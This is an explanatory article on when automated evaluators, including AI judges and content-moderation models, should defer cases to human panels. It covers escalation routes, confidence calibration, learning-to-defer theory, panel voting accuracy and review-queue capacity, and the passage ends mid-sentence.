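# When automated AI evaluators should defer to human panels, and how deferral fails

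## Automated evaluators, human panels and the ways a case passes between them

An automated evaluator is software that gives a verdict on an item, such as a grade for an essay, a preference between two chatbot answers, or a decision to take down a post. An AI judge is an automated evaluator built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Automated evaluators are cheap and fast, but they make mistakes, so the organisations that run them usually keep people for part of the work. An evaluator defers when it passes a case to people instead of giving a final verdict. Those people often form a human panel, which is two or more people whose separate or joint judgements are combined into one verdict. Companies that test AI models and platforms that moderate users' posts both face the practical questions of which cases an evaluator should pass on and what goes wrong when it does.

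### A pair of answers and a reported post

A developer may want to know which of two chatbot answers to the same question is better, perhaps to train the next model on thousands of such preferences. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial service, JEV, that makes this choice. It is instructed to choose the better response on factual correctness, valid reasoning, instruction following, relevance and safety, and not to favour an answer for its length or confident style. It must pick A or B and cannot declare a tie. JEV writes no explanation, but returns a probability for each label. The larger probability serves as its confidence, which is meant to show how likely the verdict is to be right. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, the researchers run each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results.

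Escalation means passing a case to a higher level of review, whether that is a stronger model or a person. In this design, a case escalates when JEV's confidence falls below a set threshold. Across 4,850 test items, which included checks of single answers as well as pairs, a threshold of 0.9 would keep 3,744 of JEV's verdicts and send the other 1,106 cases to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that costs about 277 times as much per judgement. The two judges were about equally accurate on the verdicts that would stand (94.7% and 94.4%). On the rest, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%, so escalation would improve accuracy but still leave a quarter of those cases wrong.

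The other setting, content moderation at Meta, is messier. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second, reportedly AI-generated video of a woman adjusting her dress. The next day an automated Meta system that looks for harmful posts likely to go viral flagged the video, but no person reviewed it. A few days later two users reported it and one of them appealed to Meta, but still no person reviewed it. That user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body outside Meta with binding authority over the company's decisions on individual posts. According to the Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's experts examined the post only after the Board raised it. They found no violation and restricted the video to adults. The Board disagreed and required Meta to remove it. A panel of five Board members considers such a case, and a majority of the full Board must approve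 the decision.

### Four routes to human review

A case can reach people because the evaluator's reported confidence is low, a rule reserves its whole category for people, an auditor drew it at random, or somebody complained. Companies combine these routes in different ways, and how they should do so with newer language models is an open question. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board asked the public for views on routing and escalation to human review.

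In the JEV example, cases pass to humans when the evaluator's confidence is low. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a version for posts, in which one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a human team. The share of cases that the evaluator decides itself is its coverage, which was about 77% for JEV at a confidence threshold of 0.9. This route misses confident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with high confidence. Raising the threshold catches some of them but lowers coverage. JEV gave a confidence of exactly 1 to 2,332 items and was wrong on about 2% of them by the benchmarks' labels (some of which are themselves mistaken), and no threshold short of sending everything to review would have caught those errors.

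Platforms do not always send the most uncertain posts to human reviewers first. Meta says it prioritizes posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Other things equal, a post with a 95% chance of breaking the rules is reviewed before one with a 50% chance, even though the second is more uncertain and a reviewer would change its outcome far more often.

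A category rule sends certain types of case to people regardless of the evaluator's confidence. Under the plans in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts and handle referrals to law enforcement, even as more advanced AI takes over other enforcement. People have a chance to catch every error in the reserved categories, including confident ones, but the rule doesn't help with errors elsewhere. It also takes a lot of human time, since most cases in a high-stakes category may be easy.

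A random audit gives every decision the same chance of review, so it can find any kind of error, but only among the decisions it samples. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, gives the example of one million removals, of which 99% are correct and about 10,000 are wrong. An audit of 1,000 of these removals would find roughly ten of the errors and leave the other 9,990 uncorrected. The audit does provide an estimate of the overall error rate, including errors that nobody contested. But auditors who learned the same rulebook in the same training as the system's designers can share the system's misreadings, and the estimated error rate is then too low.

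An appeal is a request by an affected person for review of a verdict the evaluator has already given. It can catch an error that the evaluator made with confidence, if someone notices the error, cares enough to contest it and knows how. It can also bring in facts that the evaluator never had. In the Instagram case, the user who appealed said that the video impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. In the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, Meta reversed its decision and took down an antisemitic post after the Board brought a user's appeal to its attention.

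People who appeal are not a random sample, so successful appeals are a poor basis for estimating how many errors there are. Agarwal and colleagues point out that they still set a minimum. Let F be the number of wrongful removals in a set of decisions and R the number that the platform itself reversed on appeal, on the same evidence and under the same rules. Some reversals may not be real admissions of error (a moderator might restore a post out of goodwill), so let ε be the share of such reversals. Then

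F ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

If a company promises an error rate of no more than 3% and then reverses 47,000 of one million removals, the reversals alone come to 4.7%. The promise could hold only if more than 36% of the reversals were something other than real admissions of error. Reversals that correct real errors set a minimum for the error rate, regardless of who appealed or why, because fewer appeals can only lower that minimum. But a low number of reversals doesn't show whether the decisions that nobody appealed were correct. Confirmed user reports similarly set a minimum for the number of harmful posts that the system wrongly left up.

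Appeals come after the harm, though, and do not guarantee human review. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* describes a video that two users reported to Meta and then appealed, but neither the reports nor the appeals led to human review. Appeals also depend on an affected person to make them. Nobody is likely to complain that an AI judge preferred the wrong one of two answers in a training set, so a developer who uses such judges has to rely on the other three routes.

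### What a confidence number can and cannot do

How well the low-confidence route works depends on the calibration and discrimination of the confidence number, two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct verdicts, so about 80% of verdicts given at 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

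Here are two invented judges, each with ten cases, eight of them right.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Five verdicts at confidence 0.9 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 5 right |
| Five verdicts at confidence 0.7 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 2 wrong |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of verdicts right | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Right among those kept at a threshold of 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

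Both judges are well calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80%. They also have the same expected calibration error, 0.10, on a common and finer measure that groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. Yet with a threshold of 0.8 and a coverage of 50%, deferral removes every error from the verdicts Judge Y keeps, while the verdicts Judge X keeps are still only 80% accurate. The people who receive Judge X's five deferred cases find one mistake, as many as they could expect in five cases chosen at random.

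Better calibration cannot fix Judge X either. Its owner could assign a confidence of 0.8 to all ten verdicts, which would make the calibration perfect but leave the AUROC at 0.5. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that good calibration does not imply good discrimination, or the reverse. Discrimination matters first when deciding which cases to defer. Calibration matters when someone chooses the threshold by weighing the harm of an error against the effort of a review, because that calculation treats the confidence score as the actual probability that the verdict is correct.

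### Two reasons a case is hard

Everything so far has assumed that verdicts are right or wrong, and often they are. JEV scored 68.4% on logic puzzles where GPT-6 scored 95.9%, because a judge has to solve the puzzle to reach a sound verdict. Human adjudicators on Li and colleagues' team reviewed 69 difficult pairs on which the two judges disagreed. They sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and left 11 undecided. Cases like these are hard for JEV because it lacks a skill that people and better models have. A panel that reviews them can correct JEV's mistakes.

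In a contested case, competent people disagree with each other. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes a study in which 288 participants chose between arguments on quality, and two participants agreed only 56.0% of the time, against 50% by chance. An AI judge matched the majority vote 72.0% of the time. Comparing those two figures overstates the judge's advantage, because the first measures agreement between two individuals and the second measures agreement with a majority. If every pair of arguments divided a large group in the same proportion, 56% agreement would mean a split of about 67 to 33, and an ordinary participant would match the majority about 67% of the time. By that estimate, the judge was slightly better than an ordinary participant at guessing the majority's choice, and there was no right answer beyond that choice for it to find.

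An AI judge may disagree with people because it makes errors or because its tastes differ, and a low agreement rate alone doesn't show which. In *DSArena* (2026), three current AI judges agreed with human votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons between data analyses. Part of the disagreement seems to reflect taste, since the people leaned more towards faster runs and visually richer reports, while the judges leaned more towards analyses with more tool calls and more files. Estimating how much of the rest was error would require knowing how often the people agreed with each other.

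A judge's instructions can also hide the problem. JEV must choose A or B, but the human adjudicators could answer that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that they could not tell. They gave one of these three answers on many of the pairs that both judges had supposedly got wrong.

In a contested case, the panel's job is to make a legitimate decision, which means that people with the authority to decide do so through a procedure the losing side has some reason to accept. Yadav (2026) builds this into his model of content moderation in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, where escalation ends in "an authoritative human policy decision" and need not recover any objective truth. This affects how to build a panel. Adding reviewers helps to average out individual mistakes when a case has a correct answer, but when it has none, adding them gives a more precise measure of how opinion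 is divided, and the choice of who sits on the panel can settle the outcome.

A model's low confidence may be a poor guide to which cases people disagree on. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 0.96 probability of being toxic, while 40% of raters had called it toxic. Its confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided raters most (AUROC 0.46), but it was the better of the two signals Yadav compared for finding automatic actions that were likely to be serious mistakes. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) instead runs several AI agents on each post and records whether they reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar justifications. That pattern was better than the amount of disagreement among the agents at identifying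 posts on which human annotators disagreed.

Real cases can be hard in both ways at once. In the Instagram case, Meta's systems and staff lacked the woman's identity, which the user who appealed said they knew. Meta and the Board also disagreed about what should count as a sign that she had not consented. Meta was wary of third-party reports because false claims could lead to the removal of images that consenting adults had shared. The Board gave more weight to victims who may have no account to report from. More information would have settled who the woman was, but not the dispute over the rule.

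### Where deferral breaks down

Deferral can fail before any person is involved, when the evaluator does not identify a case as hard. It may give a wrong verdict with high confidence, or it may fail to detect that a case is contested.

Deferral can also fail because a case sent for human review is never reviewed. Review capacity, the number of cases that the available people can examine in a given time, does not grow when more cases are sent. In the Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, Meta's automated systems flagged a video as possible misinformation, and Meta put it in the queue for fact-checkers. The fact-checkers had too many posts to get to it, and the video drew about 100,000 views.

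Meta's *How review teams work* describes each reviewer working through an assigned queue of posts one by one. A reviewer hours into a queue may be tired, and one who can see the machine's verdict may lean towards it. Either effect is hard to detect from records, because they look the same whether the reviewer upheld a decision after careful thought or without much thought.

Finally, a ruling can have the wrong precedent effect, meaning its influence on how later cases are decided. A decision that depended on unusual facts can become a rule for cases without those facts, or a sound decision can change nothing beyond the post in question. In a 2024 case about explicit AI images of public figures, the Board had recommended that Meta treat AI generation as a sign of non-consent. Meta extended its definition of intimate imagery to cover AI-generated material but did not adopt that sign. When its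 experts eventually examined the Instagram video, they left it up because they found no accepted sign of non-consent.

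## The mathematics of deciding when to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the penalty for giving no answer is c, the machine should decline to answer whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. Most later theory of deferral starts from this rule.

The reasoning is short. Let p be the probability that the machine's best answer is right, and let w_e, w_c and w_r be the costs of a wrong answer, a right answer and no answer. Answering costs (1 − p) × w_e + p × w_c on average, and declining costs w_r. Declining is therefore cheaper when

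1 − p > (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c).

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) ties Chow's threshold to the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. Suppose a right verdict costs nothing and a review costs 5. An evaluator should then keep verdicts that are at least 50% likely to be right if an error costs 10, 95% if it costs 100, and 99.5% if it costs 1,000. Because errors about spam and death threats have different costs, a platform that uses the same confidence threshold for both has the wrong threshold for at least one of them.

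The two possible errors on a case can also have different losses. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the general rule, which is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected loss unless declining to give a verdict has a lower one. In an invented example, a post has a 10% chance of being a real threat. Leaving up a real threat has a loss of 200, and removing a harmless post has a loss of 20. The expected loss is therefore 20 for leaving the post up and 18 for removing it, so removal is the better verdict even though the post is probably harmless. Sending the post for review, with a loss of 5, is better than either verdict.

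Chow's rule only requires the confidence number to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, a verdict stands whenever its probability exceeds 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Comparing the evaluator with the people

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every declined case, whoever receives it afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, described a melanoma detection model that is very inaccurate on a rare form without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper proposed "learning to defer", in which the decision to hand over a case depends on how well the person would judge it.

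Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss of the combined system as

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_human(x, y, m) × 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Here x is what the evaluator can see of a case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the evaluator's verdict, and m is the human verdict. The function r(x) is 1 if the evaluator defers and 0 if it doesn't, and 1{...} is 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over cases. Each case therefore adds either the evaluator's loss or the human's loss.

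This makes the best rule easy to derive, because one can choose r separately for each x. Keeping the case costs the evaluator's expected loss given x, deferring costs the human's, and the cheaper option wins. Now charge C for an error and c for a review. Write a(x) for the probability that the evaluator is right and b(x) for the probability that the people are right. Deferral is better when

C × (1 − b(x)) + c < C × (1 − a(x)),

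which is the same as b(x) − a(x) > c / C. The people's advantage in accuracy has to exceed the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the people are always right, b(x) is 1 and Chow's rule returns. Madras and Mozannar's frameworks both contain it as a special case, and Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives match whenever the human's loss is the same on every case.

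Two invented cases show the difference, with an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator likely to be right | 70% | 90% |
| Panel likely to be right | 65% | 99% |
| Expected cost if the evaluator decides | 30 | 10 |
| Expected cost of the panel's errors | 35 | 1 |
| Expected cost of deferring, with review | 40 | 6 |

In Case A the evaluator is unsure, but deferring is the worse choice even if the review is free. In Case B the evaluator is fairly confident, but deferring reduces the expected cost of error by 9 and the review costs only 5. A rule that defers whenever confidence is below 0.8 would be wrong in both cases, because it would defer in Case A and not in Case B.

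In Case B, higher stakes favor deferral, which becomes worthwhile once an error costs more than about 56. In Case A, higher stakes make deferral worse. If an error costs 1,000, the panel's errors cost 350 on average and the evaluator's cost 300. A company that reserves its most serious category of cases for people is assuming that people judge them better, or it has a reason other than accuracy.

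The test of the commercial judge JEV provides numbers for this comparison, with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in place of the panel. On the low-confidence cases, GPT-6 Astra was 7.3 points more accurate than JEV, which justifies escalation if an error costs more than about 14 times as much as the second opinion. On the cases JEV would keep, GPT-6 Astra was slightly less accurate, so escalating them would have cost money without improving accuracy on average.

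The people may have information that the evaluator lacks, like the Instagram user who recognised a friend in a video. The rule accounts for this only on average, because b(x) is how often people are right on cases that look like this one to the evaluator. If the extra information helps with one post in a hundred and nothing visible to the evaluator distinguishes that post, the evaluator cannot single it out for review.

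### Learning the rule from past verdicts

Nobody knows a(x) and b(x) exactly, so a developer has to estimate the rule from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label. An evaluator that sorts posts into "remove" and "keep" gets a third label, "defer". It scores all three and chooses the one with the highest score.

Training adjusts the evaluator's internal numbers to reduce its loss, and the system loss is a poor guide for that when it simply counts mistakes (the "0-1 loss"). A small adjustment usually changes no verdict at all, so the count stays the same and gives no hint of which way to go. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smoother function that stands in for the count. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate for one case is

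−log q_y − 1{m = y} × log q_defer,

where the q's are the scores converted into positive shares that add up to 1. The first term falls as the right verdict's share grows. The second falls as the share of "defer" grows, but it applies only if the human got the case right.

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also yields the best rule under the original loss, as is true here. Over many cases that look alike, its average is lowest when each verdict's share is proportional to the probability that the verdict is right, and the share of "defer" is proportional to b(x). With free review, Case A gives shares of about 0.42 and 0.18 for the two verdicts and 0.39 for "defer", so the evaluator keeps the case. Case B gives 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, so it defers. The cost of deferring can include a review fee. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri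 and Zhong, 2024) defines this cost as a weighted human error plus a constant. In Case B the fee is 5% of the cost of an error, so the evaluator still defers, by 0.94 for deferring to 0.90 for keeping the case.

An inconsistent surrogate can fail badly. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels and proved the extension inconsistent. They then used it to train a system on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. The system learned never to defer because its own loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the expert always looked like the worse choice.

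Consistency, though, assumes that the evaluator can represent any rule and has unlimited data. Real evaluators are more limited. Realizable consistency is a different guarantee: if some rule the evaluator can represent makes no errors, minimising the surrogate will find such a rule. Mao and colleagues note that Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks this property, and they construct surrogates that have both kinds of consistency.

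A limited evaluator also does better if it learns its verdicts and its deferrals together, because it can then specialise in the cases that people get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with a simpler method that estimates the evaluator's confidence and the human's separately, then gives the decision to whichever estimate is higher. In simulations where the evaluator could separate two classes only with a straight line, joint training was 6.4 points more accurate on average. They also tested both methods on photographs, using answers sampled from real annotators who were right about 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% accuracy and decided 52% of the images itself. The simpler method decided 79% itself and reached 95.1%, which is no better than sending every image to a person but requires far less human work.

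Higher average accuracy can hide harm to a group. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged posts in African-American English than other posts. The gap was 0.226 for the evaluator alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the simpler method combined the evaluator and the expert, the gap rose to 0.449. A system may be unfair even with a fair reviewer, because the choice of which posts reach the reviewer also affects the gap.

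All of this training needs triples of a case x, its right answer y, and a human verdict m on the same case, though it uses only whether the verdict was right. The triples must include cases that the evaluator would normally decide itself, because otherwise we can't tell whether people would have done better on them. A platform's ordinary records lack human verdicts on those cases because its reviewers see only the cases sent to them. Mozannar and Sontag propose collecting human verdicts on part of the data, training a second model to predict where people err, and using its predictions to fill in the rest. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling verdicts from many people instead of studying one, citing evidence that people tend to err in similar ways.

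### Changing experts and experts with advice

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the method to several experts but lists changes in expert behaviour and availability among the things its analysis leaves out. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) address such changes in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* by replacing b(x) with b_t(x), the probability that the person is right at time t. The best rule keeps its form, but it may defer the same case at nine in the morning but not at five in the afternoon. Their system estimates b_t(x) partly from whether the person got recent deferred cases right. An evaluator that stops deferring to a tired reviewer therefore stops receiving this evidence and cannot detect when the reviewer recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check the reviewer's current accuracy.

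*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds such exploration into its method. Experts may join or leave, their reliability may drift, and after each case the system learns only whether the option it chose was correct. It picks an option at random with a small probability that shrinks over time. Under the paper's assumptions, the system's total excess loss over the best fixed policy grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The bound on the average excess per case therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so a thousand times as many cases make it ten times smaller. That is slow progress for a small organisation, and the random choices send some real cases to the wrong decision-maker.

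The system can also choose what information the reviewer sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and a source of information together, such as a search result or a user's payment history, before it sees what the source contains. The best rule picks the pairing with the lowest expected total of errors and fees, and it also considers each expert with no advice. It may therefore choose an expert who is worse unaided if the right information helps that expert enough.

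A natural surrogate for this double choice is inconsistent. It multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice. Suppose the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But in one version of the surrogate, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of the two losses, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The system picks the second expert because its score is lower, even though the first scores badly only because of its loss with advice, which nobody would have used. Montreuil and colleagues' alternative estimates the error of each pairing of expert and advice directly and adds the fees afterwards. On a fact-checking task where the experts were AI models, its average loss was 0.576, slightly lower than the 0.584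 of a standard consistent surrogate.

### What a panel adds

So far b(x) could describe one person or several. Suppose each reviewer is right 75% of the time and the reviewers err independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84.

For five reviewers, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² ≈ 0.90.

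Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each panel member is right more often than not, the accuracy of a majority vote rises with the size of the panel and approaches 100%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof. If each member is right only 45% of the time, a majority of three is right about 43% of the time, so the panel is less accurate than a single member. This is a real risk with deferral because it selects hard cases, and a reviewer who is right on 75% of all cases may do much worse on those.

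Whether an evaluator should defer can depend on the number of reviewers. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time should keep a case rather than give it to one of these reviewers, but it should defer to a panel of three if review is cheap. Review often isn't cheap, so the choice also depends on the cost of an error. If each reviewer costs 5 and each error costs 100, the expected cost is 30 with one reviewer, 30.6 with three and 35.4 with five, so adding reviewers raises the total. If each error costs 1,000, the figures are 255, 171 and 129, and the panel of five is clearly the best of the three options. An organisation can also save work by calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree. This always produces the same verdict as a full panel of three, and under the assumptions above it takes an average of 2.4 reviewers per case.

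The margin of a vote helps show how far to trust the result. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right as 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each voter's accuracy, q is 1 − p and d is the margin in votes. With 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. When reviewers are each right 75% of the time, a unanimous panel of three is right 96% of the time, but a 2–1 verdict is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single reviewer's.

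All these figures assume independent errors, but reviewers who learned one rulebook in the same training are unlikely to err independently. One standard model adds an outside opinion leader whom the reviewers sometimes follow. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that influence into correlations between votes. In a very simple version, the leader is also right 75% of the time, and all the reviewers follow the leader on the same 40% of cases and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then 0.4.

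| Panel size | Independent errors | Shared verdict on 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| Very large | near 100% | near 90% |

Shared errors take away a third or more of the panel's gain, and adding reviewers can't raise its accuracy above 90%. A correlation of 0.4 is a plausible assumption, at least for machines. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Human panels may well share fewer errors, but a company would have to measure this.

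The average correlation between voters isn't enough to predict a panel's accuracy either. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work that panels with the same correlations between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right. It also describes a result in which a majority does better than it would with independent votes, which can happen if the errors of different groups tend to offset one another. That favours choosing reviewers with different backgrounds over simply adding more reviewers.

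### When skill and capacity are not fixed

The optimal rule treats b(x) as a fixed property of people, whatever the evaluator does. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested this with 226 participants, who each classified 150 photographs of galaxies that a learning-to-defer system had deferred as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of their images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. They received no feedback, and the researchers tentatively suggest that long runs of the same answer made them doubt their own judgement and switch when they shouldn't have.

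Deferring whenever people are more accurate than the evaluator is circular, because deferral changes the mix of cases people see, which can change their accuracy. For example, an evaluator might be right on 70% of smooth galaxies. Its developers measure people's accuracy on a balanced sample, find that it is 72%, and train the evaluator to defer. The evaluator then sends people mostly smooth galaxies, and their accuracy falls to 62%, below the evaluator's own. Deferral can easily produce such a lopsided mix. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. Each method then deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases in that class, compared with about a tenth of all cases.

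The system loss also puts no limit on how many cases people can review. If review capacity is scarce, the same arithmetic implies that people should first review the cases with the largest expected saving, C × (b(x) − a(x)), which are not necessarily those with the lowest evaluator confidence. At an error cost of 100, Case B saves 9. A case on which the evaluator is 60% likely to be right and the panel 65% saves only 5, so it should wait, even though the evaluator's confidence in it is much lower. This ordering doesn't account for the possibility that a long queue may make reviewers less accurate.

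### What the loss means on a contested case

Every formula above contains y, the right answer. Dang and colleagues say that without a consistent source of truth, deferring to experts would be "ill-posed", because nobody could judge how reliable an expert is. But the usual test datasets often define y by a vote. As Pesenti and colleagues describe, the right answer for each galaxy in one dataset is the majority view of 30 people, and for each tweet in a widely used hate-speech collection it is the majority view of three. A human "error" on one of these tweets may only mean that two other people outvoted that person.

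One way to keep the mathematics is to accept this and define y as the majority view in some large population. A panel is then a small sample of that population. In the study of persuasive arguments, where people's choices suggested a typical split of about 67 to 33, a panel of three would match the majority about 75% of the time and a panel of five about 80%. The AI judge's 72% is only slightly below the figure for the panel of three, so deferring to that panel would gain little for the work of three people. At a split of 55 to 45, even a panel of five would match the majority only 59% of the time, and its verdict would depend largely on who was on it.

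Another way is to define the correct answer as the panel's verdict, much as Yadav does when escalation ends in an authoritative policy decision. Then m equals y on every deferred case, b(x) is 1, and the rule becomes Chow's again, which is to defer when the chance of mispredicting the panel exceeds c / C. This is workable, but it makes the panel correct by definition. Suppose that similar panels would remove a certain post 60% of the time. Even an evaluator with complete knowledge of panels could predict the ruling with only 60% accuracy, so it would defer unless reviews were very expensive. The panel might then vote to keep the post, and that would count as correct, even though a similar panel might have removed it. Adding members to such a panel cannot make it more accurate, although it may make its rulings more predictable.

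The reason to send that post to people has to be something other than accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag's loss function can include such a reason, because the value it assigns to each verdict can depend on the case and on who decides it. A platform could add a penalty whenever a machine has the last word on a contested post. If the panel is no more accurate than the machine, the post should go to people when that penalty is larger than the cost of the review. The right size for the penalty can't be worked out from past verdicts, so someone with the authority to set it has to choose.

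## Models of limited and tiring reviewers

Chow's rule and most of its successors put no limit on how many cases an evaluator defers. Real review teams have a limit, and trouble starts before they reach it. Suppose an evaluator receives 100,000 cases a day and its reviewers can clear 1,000. The simplest textbook model is a single-server queue, which treats the team as one fast reviewer who takes cases one at a time. If λ cases arrive per day on average and the reviewer can clear μ per day, the mean time from deferral to verdict is

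W = 1 / (μ − λ).

| Share of cases deferred | Cases deferred per day | Mean time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 900 | 14 minutes |
| 0.95% | 950 | 29 minutes |
| 0.99% | 990 | 2.4 hours |
| 1.10% | 1,100 | no stable average; the backlog grows by 100 cases a day |

Raising the deferral rate from 0.90% to 0.99% adds only nine deferrals per 10,000 cases, but it makes the mean time ten times longer. A slightly different threshold or a busy news day could easily add that many. Overload also takes a long time to undo. After 30 days at 1.10%, a new case has about 3,000 others ahead of it, which is three days' work. If the rate then returns to 0.90%, the team reduces the backlog by only 100 cases a day and needs another 30 days to clear it.

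The formula holds only when λ is smaller than μ. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short and a few long), that review continues around the clock, and that no case leaves the queue unreviewed. Different assumptions change the numbers more than the pattern. With ten reviewers who each clear 100 cases a day, the mean times at 0.90% and 0.99% are 24 minutes and about two and a half hours. If every case took a single reviewer exactly the same time, they would be about 8 minutes and 1.2 hours. Bursts of arrivals lengthen the waits.

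A capacity of 1% is high for a large platform. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. To review 1% of those posts, each reviewer would have to clear roughly 1,300 every day.

### Choosing what joins the queue

A harmful post can do damage while it waits for review, so the decision to defer it should depend on the queue's length. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the evaluator provisionally keeps or removes each post and separately decides whether to queue it for review. The model measures the harm each post does per period it stays up, with positive values for harmful posts and negative values for benign ones. The evaluator can observe only a post's type, while a reviewer can observe the true value.

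Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds on the average harm of each type of post. They remove posts above the upper threshold, keep posts below the lower one and review those in between. One of Lykouris and Weng's two objections to this practice is that the average hides how much posts of the same type differ. In an invented example, half the posts of one type have a harm of +1 and half have a harm of −1, so the average is 0. Without review, the expected loss is 0.5 per period whether the platform keeps such posts or removes them. For another type, 60% of posts have a harm of +10 and 40% have a harm of −10. The average of +2 looks clearly harmful, but removing all these posts has an expected loss of 4 per period because 40% of them are benign. Reviewing the second type is therefore worth eight times as much, but thresholds on the average could send reviewers only the first.

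They also object that fixed thresholds don't respond to changes in the number of posts or reviewers. They propose multiplying the loss that a review would prevent in each period by the number of periods for which people will view the post. The post joins the queue only if a weighted version of this total exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The same post may therefore get a review on a quiet morning but only an automatic decision on a busy evening.

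Lykouris and Weng prove an upper bound on the rule's average excess loss over a benchmark with the same limited capacity. If the evaluator decides everything, or people review everything, the excess can grow in proportion to the longest time a post stays in circulation. Under their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so a lifetime 100 times as long makes the bound ten times as large. No deterministic rule can guarantee slower growth.

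The evaluator also learns from the labels reviewers give, and posts that skip the queue get no label. An evaluator that is wrong about a whole type of post may therefore stay wrong if it never sends that type for review. Lykouris and Weng add a small second queue for posts whose labels would be especially useful for later decisions. Reviewers take these posts first, but the queue holds only one at a time, so learning doesn't use up the team's capacity.

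However well an evaluator picks its cases, a small team can correct only so much. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, express this as

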